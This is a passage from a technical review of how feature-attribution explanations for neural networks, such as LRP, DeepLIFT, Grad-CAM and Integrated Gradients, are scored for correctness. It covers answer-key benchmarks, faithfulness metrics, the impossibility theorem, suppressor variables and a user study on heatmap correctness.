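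Sign agreement separates the groups less well. Higgs and colleagues attribute this to the equations fixing the sign of each derivative, but that can't be quite right, because the derivative of $dz/dt$ with respect to $x$ is $y$, which is positive on one lobe and negative on the other. Multiplying a derivative by a negative state also reverses its sign. In the system's original units, $x$ and $y$ are negative about half of the time and $z$ never is, so multiplying by the state preserves about two thirds of the signs, and a mismatched score of 0.65 is therefore not evidence of real agreement.

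Gradient times input had a correlation of 0.95 with LRP's epsilon and gamma rules but only 0.68 with $\alpha_1\beta_0$. The epsilon result was predictable because that rule is nearly the same as gradient times input on a ReLU network. The gamma result is less informative than it looks because Higgs and colleagues used the gamma and $\alpha_1\beta_0$ rules only in the penultimate layer, with the epsilon rule everywhere else. All three versions of LRP are therefore mostly the epsilon rule, and the correlation with $\alpha_1\beta_0$ could well be lower than 0.68 if that rule were used throughout.

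### Errors in the network and errors in the explanation

Higgs and colleagues point out that their references do not depend on the network, but the references do depend on the explanation methods. Gradient times input uses the same formula as the second reference, so its score can only show whether the network learned the right derivatives. The same is true of the plain gradient. Software computes a network's gradient to within rounding error, so any larger gap between it and the physical derivative comes from the network. For LRP, a gap can come from the network or from the propagation rule, and the score does not separate the two.

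The network's errors matter even though its forecasts are excellent. Forecasts were best on the lobes, where small errors grow slowly, but the explanations from six of the seven methods agreed least with their matched references there. Higgs and colleagues suggest that a network can have the wrong slopes in such regions and still forecast well.

They cite a similar case from real weather forecasting. The derivatives of GraphCast, a neural weather model, were numerically exact but overestimated the effect of moisture by an order of magnitude compared with a conventional model. A gradient explanation of GraphCast would therefore describe the model correctly but fail if judged by the physics.

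The study did not include DeepLIFT or Grad-CAM, and it would be hard to add them. DeepLIFT with the mean state as its baseline could be compared with the integrated reference, but its attributions can depend on a network's architecture, and the equations have no architecture. They also have no feature maps, which Grad-CAM needs. The $\alpha_1\beta_0$ rule has a similar problem because it uses a different reference point at every neuron, so derivative times state was not quite the right answer to score it against.

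With only three inputs, some of the scores are also coarse. Random guessing picks the most important input a third of the time, and if there are no ties, the rank correlation for a single output can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Higgs and colleagues call Lorenz-63 a best case, because researchers rarely have exact equations for the systems they forecast.

Even when the exact equations are known, someone has to choose the baseline for Integrated Gradients. When Higgs and colleagues moved it from the mean state to the far edge of the left lobe, importance almost vanished on much of that lobe and grew towards the right one. They regard both maps as correct answers to different questions.

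### A sum of separate contributions

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, avoided part of this problem by using a function without interactions:

$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \cdots + C_N(x_N), \quad C_i(0) = 0.$$

With a baseline of zero, feature $i$ contributes $C_i(x_i)$. Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and occlusion would all return exactly this number if applied to $F$. The answer key is therefore based on the claim these methods share, that an attribution is a contribution relative to zero, and does not favour any of them. The drawback is that the benchmark cannot test how a method divides credit for an interaction between features.

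The features are sea surface temperatures at 458 places around the world, expressed as deviations from normal. Each $C_i$ is a line with five bends. Mamalakis and colleagues generated a million artificial maps with realistic correlations between places and trained a ReLU network on 900,000 of them. The network explained just over 99% of the variance in $F$ on the remaining maps.

| Explanation | Average correlation with the true contributions |
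|---|---|
| Gradient and SmoothGrad, network | About 0 |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LRP-0, network | About 0.8 |
| Gradient times input, linear regression | About 0.55 |

The model in the bottom row is linear, so gradient times input is an exact explanation of it. The whole gap between 0.55 and 1 therefore came from the model, which accounted for only 65% of the variance.

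Integrated Gradients would return the key if applied to $F$, so its shortfall of about 0.2 on the network must come from differences between the network and $F$, apart from small numerical errors. One likely cause is that neighbouring places have similar temperatures, so the network can shift weight from one to another with hardly any effect on its predictions.

Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation of 1 cannot be reached because the network only approximates $F$, but they consider the comparison fair when the network is nearly perfect. The follow-up with convolutional networks, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, takes the same position, and its network classified just over 99% of test images correctly. But the 0.8 shows that predictions can be nearly perfect while the contributions behind them are noticeably wrong.

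The gradient's score of about 0 does not indicate an error either. The temperature deviations are negative as often as positive, so slopes and contributions would be uncorrelated on average even if the network had learned every slope exactly.

The benchmark did expose a weakness of the $\alpha_1\beta_0$ rule. In one example, the rule gave positive relevance to the whole Atlantic, which had lowered the output. Leaving out negative evidence would explain zeros there, but not positive values. A small additive function shows how they can arise:

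$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(5x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1).$$

At $(1, 1)$ the three terms are 1, 5 and −3, so the output is 3 and $x_1$ contributes −2. The rule drops the −3 and splits the output between the other two terms in the ratio 1 to 5, which gives $x_1$ a relevance of +0.5. That number describes a real path through the network, but most people would take it to mean that $x_1$ raised the output. When Mamalakis and colleagues applied the rule to a linear model, which has no such competing paths, they found that it highlighted only positive contributors.

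### Networks with weights set by hand

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) object to judging explanations against what a network is supposed to have learned. They trained a network to distinguish two pictures, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. It classified both correctly. It still did so when they removed the central objects, but did no better than chance when they removed the edge objects. Treating both objects as important would therefore have been wrong for this network. Two training pictures are an extreme case, but they are enough to show that 100% accuracy does not guarantee that a network uses all the features it was supposed to learn.

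The objection also applies to benchmarks for Grad-CAM and related methods. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places small geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and treats the shapes as the correct explanation. This is a demanding test for coarse heatmaps, but it is valid only if the trained network relies on the shapes as intended.

Zhang and colleagues solved this problem by setting the weights by hand. Their main network identifies the most common colour among several coloured patches. Its early units detect particular colours, and its later units count the pixels of each. The correct explanation therefore assigns 1 to each pixel of the most common colour, which supports the prediction, −1 to each pixel of another colour, which counts against it, and 0 to the background, which has no effect.

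A gradient could not have provided the correct explanation here. The unit that detects the value $N$ outputs 1 at $N$ and falls to 0 at $N - 1$ and $N + 1$, so every detected pixel has a value at which the unit's output peaks and the derivative does not exist.

The key shows which pixels change the output when added or removed, and in which direction, but not by how much. The baseline is the background colour. For example, a second network counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after division by 30, so an image with 100 white pixels gives 10. Removing one white pixel lowers the output by 1, but dividing the output equally among all 100 gives each 0.1. Zhang and colleagues rescale the attributions to a maximum of 1, so both answers get a perfect score. LRP, DeepSHAP (a relative of DeepLIFT that approximates Shapley values) and Integrated Gradients all scored nearly perfectly on this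 network. Zhang and colleagues do not name the LRP rule in their list of settings, so little can be concluded about LRP in general from this result.

On the colour network, DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is poor at telling positive from negative contributions. However, they ran it with a black baseline, although the true background was a very dark grey, and they had built the network to behave unpredictably on unfamiliar colours, including black. Integrated Gradients failed their test with the black baseline but passed with the grey one. Zhang and colleagues report no run of DeepSHAP with the grey baseline, so the black baseline may have caused its errors too.

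Grad-CAM passed, but Zhang and colleagues adjusted the test for it by scoring only the positive pixels and blurring the correct explanation to match its coarse maps. The adjusted test is a reasonable check of whether Grad-CAM finds the right region, and it avoids treating the enlarged map as if it showed each pixel's contribution.

Zhang and colleagues also used the known correct explanations to check the removal tests. They ranked eight methods by how well each matched those explanations and by each removal test, then correlated the rankings.

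| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable on unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

The low scores in the upper row support the worry that removal tests partly measure a network's reaction to strange inputs. But unfamiliar colours may not explain the whole difference between the rows because, according to the paper's appendix, the upper row uses a key with only the positive pixels, while the lower row uses one with all relevant pixels.

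Setting the weights by hand removes doubt about what the network learned, but Zhang and colleagues concede that their network does not fully resemble a trained one. They use the test only to find failures, since a method that passes on a few hand-built networks may still fail on others. *XAI-Units* (2025) similarly pairs synthetic data with handcrafted models in a set of small tests for different kinds of model behaviour.

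### Answer keys taken from the trained network

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues train a network and then find the correct explanation by intervening on it. One of their datasets consists of silhouettes of artificial birds with six parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail. They measure a part's importance as the drop in the network's output when they remove that part. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble ones the network was trained on. Because importance is measured on the network itself, the explanation is correct regardless of how accurate the network is.

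The answer key still uses occlusion's definition of importance, which is the effect of removing one part at a time. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a bird, both get an importance of zero, and a Shapley value would be scored as wrong for splitting the credit between them.

Some experiments use an attribution method's own formula to define the correct explanation. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tests attribution methods for tabular data, and on its nonlinear datasets it treats gradient times input, calculated from the true function, as the correct explanation. An attribution that correctly reports contributions from a baseline can score lower on these datasets wherever the function curves.

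Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also have an answer key for tabular data. Each feature has 100 equal steps between 0 and 1, and its importance is the drop in output when they lower it by one step. They count it as an advantage that this needs no baseline. But because a step is only 0.01, the drop is usually close to 0.01 times the derivative, so the key is again based on the gradient. For DeepLIFT, one of the nine methods they tested, such a key could mark a correct ranking as backwards, as the slopes would in the investment model.

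## What a common definition of correctness would need

Every score, with or without an answer key, relies on some definition of correctness. Shanklin and colleagues propose a way to write that definition down so that people can see where two scores differ. They argue that the search for a single correct definition is misguided, and they do not offer one.

### Three choices in a faithfulness score

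In their framework, a score for faithfulness consists of three choices: which inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's output at each of them, and how to combine the judgements into one number. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{Faith}(\phi) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big],$$

where $\nu$ is the distribution of comparisons, $\ell$ judges a single comparison $\omega$, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results, usually by taking the mean.

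| Score | Input to compare with the original | Judgement | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | The original minus a random perturbation | Squared gap between the predicted and actual change in output | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | The original with $n$ random features replaced | Actual drop in output, paired with the summed attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The original without its top-ranked features | Drop in output, the larger the better | Single comparison |
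| Sufficiency | The top-ranked features alone | Drop in output, the smaller the better | Single comparison |

Faithfulness correlation is the number Ancona and colleagues reported in their Sensitivity-n experiments. Sufficiency here is unrelated to the score of the same name in Klein and colleagues' benchmark, on which LRP ranked first. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight scores in this form, and the other four all disturb either the top-ranked features or the remaining ones.

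The framework covers only scores that evaluate explanations using the model's outputs at the original input and the comparison inputs. It excludes tests that retrain the network, randomise its weights or intervene on hidden layers.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the eight scores share one idea of accuracy and differ only in how they fill in its details. But they included only scores based on model outputs, so some of this agreement comes from how they selected the scores. They also mention a rival idea, that an explanation is faithful if the model's internal computation runs through it. This idea matters for LRP and Grad-CAM. An engineer who uses LRP to trace an output score through a particular network, for example, probably has something like it in mind.

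### Opposite rankings from one model

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the others' rankings. Their example has four features, each either on or off. The output is 20 when all four are on, and turning off a single feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The table gives scores for three attributions. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are computed from each attribution's top two features.

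| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity, lower is better | Sufficiency, lower is better | Comprehensiveness, higher is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one of the three measures. Infidelity here turns off one feature at a time, so the attribution that lists those four drops in output has a perfect score. But feature 1's effect depends on other features being on. With only features 1 and 2 on, the output is 1, which gives this attribution the worst sufficiency. Turning off features 3 and 4 leaves the same two features on, so the output again falls from 20 to 1, and the third attribution gets the best comprehensiveness.

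The model is ordinary, and turning a feature on never lowers its output. The scores contain no measurement error, so more samples or better software would not make them agree.

### How far the use of an explanation settles the choice

Shanklin and colleagues hold that the choice between such scores has to depend on how the explanation will be used, and Subhash and colleagues give a simple example that supports this view. A loan applicant who acts on a list of features needs every item to work, while a scientist looking for new protein interactions may prefer a few false leads to a missed discovery, so the same explanation could serve one of them well and the other badly.

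Shanklin and colleagues work through one case in detail, the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. The notice has to state the principal reasons for the refusal. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing these reasons. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their predicted log-odds of default among factors such as credit history, and gives the factors with the largest shares as the reasons.

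The purpose of the notice helps a good deal in choosing the reference. A refused applicant wants to know why the application was refused rather than approved, and what to improve. Both questions suggest using a profile just above the approval threshold rather than an outstanding applicant's. The procedure allows such a reference, although its illustration used a profile at the 75th percentile, in the favourable direction, on every predictor.

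Interactions are harder. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2 each for credit history and credit use, 3 for missed payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would remove the whole 4. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the applicant would not learn from the notice that it was worth checking.

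Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not work in general. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, then when both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, and both factors score zero. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. So even for one narrow legal use, knowing the purpose rules out some definitions but does not determine which of the rest to use.

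### A claim for each method

Before anyone can score an explanation for correctness, someone has to specify what its numbers mean, in which units, relative to which reference point and at which layer of the network, and which changes to the input count as a fair test. The score must also distinguish errors in the explanation from errors in the model.

The following table does not come from any published source. It is a new construction, based on how each method computes its values.

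| | Plain gradient | LRP | DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | How fast the output changes as each feature changes | How a named rule divides the output among the features | How much each feature contributed to the change in output from the baseline | Where patterns that favour the class on average appear |
| Units | Output per unit of input | Output | Output | Output before the ReLU and rescaling, none afterwards |
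| Reference point | None | Zero for LRP-0; a different root at each neuron for the gamma and $\alpha_1\beta_0$ rules | The baseline that the user chose | Zero activation, which the formula leaves implicit |
| Layer | Input | Input, by way of every layer above it | Input, by way of every layer above it | The chosen feature maps |
| Fair changes | Very small ones | Setting features to zero, for LRP-0 without biases; none agreed for the other two rules | Resetting features to the baseline | A small, equal change across one whole map, to test its weight |
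| Check for method error | Estimate the slope from the network's outputs | Gradient times input, for LRP-0 on ReLU networks; none for the other two rules | Compare summed attributions with the network's own output changes | Change a map, rerun the layers above and compare |

The last row requires some care. Let $T$ be the quantity that an explanation claims to report, $f$ the trained network and $F$ the true function it was meant to learn. Then

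$$\phi - T(F) = \underbrace{\phi - T(f)}_{\text{method error}} + \underbrace{T(f) - T(F)}_{\text{model error}}.$$

A comparison with the true function gives only the sum of the two errors, which can cancel. Suppose $F(x) = 2x$ and the network has learned $3x$. At $x = 1$, with a baseline of 0, the true contribution is 2 and the network's is 3. A method that reports 2 matches the true function but is wrong about the network. The matched references in the Lorenz-63 study removed the confusion between claims, but they did not separate these two errors for LRP.

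Calculating the method error requires knowing $T(f)$ without running the method. This is easy for the gradient, and for DeepLIFT one can at least check the changes in the network's output. The gamma and $\alpha_1\beta_0$ rules have no such quantity for a whole network. If the claim is only that a certain rule produced these numbers, any bug-free program makes it true, so there is nothing to score. Deep Taylor decomposition would have provided a better claim if it had held beyond single neurons.

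The table lists the more modest claim for Grad-CAM. Anyone who wants the map to show how much each location contributed would need to state that claim and use the stricter test at the feature-map layer.

### Comparing scores across methods

Would a completed table allow a fair ranking of all four methods? Consider

$$g(x) = 3x - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$$

at $x = 2$, with a baseline of 0. The output rises from 0 to 3 at $x = 1$ and then falls to 2. The gradient is −1 and DeepLIFT's attribution is 2. Each is exactly right about its own claim, so each has an error of 0, and it would be silly to call the result a tie. The two numbers give very different advice. The next table uses each to predict how the output changes, after dividing DeepLIFT's attribution by the distance from the baseline to get a slope of 1.

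| Change in the input | Actual change in output | Predicted from the gradient | Predicted from DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ rises by 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| $x$ falls to 0 | −2 | +2 | −2 |

Once we choose a particular question, we can compare the methods, but a bad score may then mean only that a method measures something else. The second row doesn't show an error in the gradient, because the gradient doesn't measure the effect of setting $x$ to 0. It is still a poor choice for someone who needs to know that effect.

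Correctness scores are comparable among methods that are explicitly defined as measuring the same quantity. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion can all measure contributions relative to a zero baseline, as can LRP-0 on a ReLU network without biases. Scoring these methods on the same sets of removed features fairly compares how well they divide the output among the features. The plain gradient can be included only if it is multiplied by the input, which changes what it measures.

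Comparing networks, even with a single method, also requires dividing each network's mean squared error by its average squared change in output, which puts their errors on a common scale. Otherwise, an error of 1 could be excellent or useless, depending on whether removing features usually changes the output by 100 or by 0.5.

### What the impossibility theorem says

The function $g$ also shows why one claim cannot replace another. The simpler function $h(x) = x$ has the same output as $g$ at the baseline and at $x = 2$, so a complete method must give $x$ an attribution of 2 in both cases. But if $x$ rises slightly above 2, $h$ rises and $g$ falls, so a reader cannot tell from the attribution alone which function it explains.

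Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this observation into a theorem. Suppose someone uses an attribution to answer a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near an input, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. Let sensitivity be the rate of correct answers that the procedure guarantees when the truth is yes, and specificity the rate it guarantees when the truth is no. Under the theorem's conditions,

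$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Ignoring the attribution and guessing "yes" 70% of the time gives a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which reaches this limit. So no procedure based on the attribution has a better guarantee than guessing.

The theorem has conditions on the method and on the models:

- The method must be complete.
- It must also be linear, which means that one can explain a model that is a sum by explaining its parts separately.
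- The class of models must be moderately rich. It has to include models that behave differently near the input and still receive the same attribution, because they also differ further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP are complete and linear. The plain gradient is not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that it can be used to answer such questions when the changes are small enough. In the example, LRP-0 gets the sign right for both $h$ and $g$, giving $x$ a relevance of 2 for $h$ and −2 for $g$. It can do this because it is not complete on networks with biases. DeepLIFT gives 2 for both, so its sign is wrong for $g$. The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, which is not complete in general and does not attribute to input features.

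The theorem limits only what a complete method can guarantee, so such a method can still do well on the models that people actually train. The theorem also doesn't contradict DeepLIFT's own claim, because the feature did contribute 2 in both cases. Sarpong and Commey describe the result too broadly when they write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Integrated Gradients satisfies the theorem's requirements, which is why the theorem applies to it.

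*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) treats the theorem as the unsurprising result that a linear explanation cannot capture a very complicated model, one with many linear pieces. The theorem is stronger than this suggests, because $g$ has only two pieces. The paper's own impossibility result concerns a different failure, in which one number per feature cannot represent even some very simple functions if they contain a single group of correlated features. It proposes attributions for groups of features instead. The product $x_1 x_2$ caused a similar problem for Sensitivity-n.

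Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once someone has a specific question, running the model several times may answer it better than a sophisticated attribution method. In the example, one evaluation at $x = 2.1$ is enough.

### Faithful to the model but misleading about the data

The discussion so far has assumed that an explanation is correct if it accurately describes the model. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that this is not enough. People use explanations to find faults in data, make scientific discoveries and choose treatments, and those uses depend on how the features relate to the thing the model predicts.

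Their main evidence is the suppressor variable, a feature that carries no information about the target by itself but helps the model to clean up another feature. Suppose that one sensor records a signal plus noise and a second sensor records only the noise:

$$x_1 = S + N, \quad x_2 = N, \quad f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2 = S.$$

The signal and the noise are independent, with mean 0 and variances of 1 and 9. The first sensor alone explains 10% of the variance in the signal, since the signal contributes 1 of the total variance of 10 in $x_1$. The second sensor alone explains none of it, but the two together explain all of it.

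The model's gradient is $(1, -1)$, so both features appear equally important. When the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, and LRP-0 and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline both attribute 4 to $x_1$ and −3 to $x_2$. These attributions describe the model exactly. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises the output from 1 to 4, as the attribution of −3 implies, and because the model is linear, the attributions also get perfect infidelity and Sensitivity-n scores. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that the second sensor measures something related to the signal.

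If the model ends in a ReLU, the $\alpha_1\beta_0$ rule's score for the suppressor depends on the noise. When the noise is 3, the rule seems to do better, because it ignores the negative term and gives the suppressor 0. When the noise is −3, the inputs are −2 and −3, and the positive term comes from $x_2$. The rule then gives the suppressor the whole output of 1, although the signal has not changed.

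Taking the correlation between the sensors into account does not fully help either. Computing Shapley values requires defining the model's output when only some of the features are known. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between replacing the missing features with reference values and averaging over the values they tend to take given the known features. If the signal and noise are normally distributed, the second approach gives an expected output of 0.4 when only $x_1$ is known and 0 when only $x_2$ is known. The Shapley values are then 0.7 and 0.3, so the suppressor still receives almost a third of the credit.

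Haufe and colleagues propose a condition that rules this out, the statistical association property, which requires that a feature with a nonzero attribution always be statistically associated with the target. They list the gradient, LRP, Integrated Gradients and SHAP among the methods that lack it. An older method, Pattern, satisfies it here because it relates each feature separately to the model's output, and the covariance with that output is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

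Suppressors are probably common. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may use age to correct for this. A doctor who saw a large attribution for age might mistake age for a risk factor, or might dismiss a sound model for relying on an irrelevant feature.

Shanklin and colleagues' framework can handle part of this objection through the choice of comparison inputs. Setting only $x_2$ to zero gives the readings $(4, 0)$, which would normally mean a signal of 4 and no noise, so the test has changed the signal as well. If testers change only the noise, both readings change together and the output stays at 1. This comparison shows that the noise doesn't affect the model's output, which is what the scientist wanted to know.

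The rest does not fit, because the association property depends on the target and the framework uses only the model. The property can conflict with faithfulness. Suppose a network has learned a chance pattern in its training data and computes $x_1 + x_3$, where $x_3$ is unrelated to the target. A faithful explanation must report $x_3$, but a method with the association property must assign it zero. A developer who needs to remove $x_3$ would be much better off with the faithful explanation.

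Haufe and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the property necessary for every purpose they discuss, including diagnosing models. Their claim that no single explanation can serve everyone is more defensible. In their own example, a developer who wants to prune unused features needs a list of everything the model uses. Even in the sensor example, a technician deciding whether to repair the second sensor should trust the −1, because the predictions would get much worse without that sensor.

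They want researchers to start with what users need to know, define it formally, and only then design a method and test it on data with known answers. Most attribution methods were developed in the reverse order, which is partly why it has been so hard to say what LRP's numbers mean.

### Whether people understand more when correctness is higher

People usually assume that a more correct explanation leads to better understanding. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this by controlling how correct the explanations were. They showed 200 people curves of 200 time points and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would label each curve A or B. The label depended on whether a certain stretch of 30 points contained a peak or a valley. Similar peaks and valleys occurred elsewhere by chance, so participants needed a heatmap to know where to look.

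Each participant was in one of four groups, for which the highlighted stretch overlapped with the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the labels of 20 more without it. Guessing would get half of them right.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Average share of correct predictions | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
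| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, probably because accuracy could not fall much further. Guessing on 20 curves would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points, close to that of the two lower groups.

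A small amount of error was enough to do this. At 70%, the heatmap still covered 21 of the 30 relevant points, but no participant in that group got more than 75% right.

Fully correct heatmaps did not guarantee understanding either. In the 100% group, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% right, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule correctly. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. Among those who saw heatmaps with 55% correctness, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw fully correct heatmaps.

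This is good evidence that correctness can matter and that its effect need not be gradual. But the thresholds do not carry over to the scores for DeepLIFT or LRP. In this study, correctness meant marking the right place, which is closest to what people expect of Grad-CAM. Nobody knows what level of infidelity would correspond to an overlap of 70%. Every group saw a heatmap, so the study cannot show whether the less correct heatmaps misled people or just didn't help them.

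The simulated AI always followed the true rule, so an explanation that was correct about the AI was also correct about the task. Baer and colleagues suggest varying these two kinds of correctness separately. That experiment could show whether a faithful explanation of a flawed model helps people notice the flaw, which is where the disagreement with Haufe and colleagues matters in practice.

### What papers should report

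Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use attributions. It asks authors to state the assumptions behind their heatmaps, which the survey organises into five choices:

- **Value function:** what the model's output means when some features are absent.
- **Reference:** what the prediction is compared with.
- **Path:** the route from the reference to the input, as in Integrated Gradients.
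- **Perturbation distribution:** which altered inputs count as nearby.
- **Conservation rule:** which quantity a method passes back through the network, and how.

For DeepLIFT, the reference and the conservation rule matter most. For LRP, specifying the conservation rule means naming the rule used in every layer, because "LRP" alone could refer to gradient times input or to something quite different.

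The five choices leave out the layer, which is more important to specify for Grad-CAM than any of them. Most of the papers that Wall and colleagues reviewed did not fully describe it. Authors should also report the layer, the units and any processing after the calculation. For a DeepLIFT heatmap, one line would often be enough, such as "contributions to the 'cat' score before the softmax function, relative to a blurred copy of the photograph, computed with the Rescale rule and summed over the colour channels".
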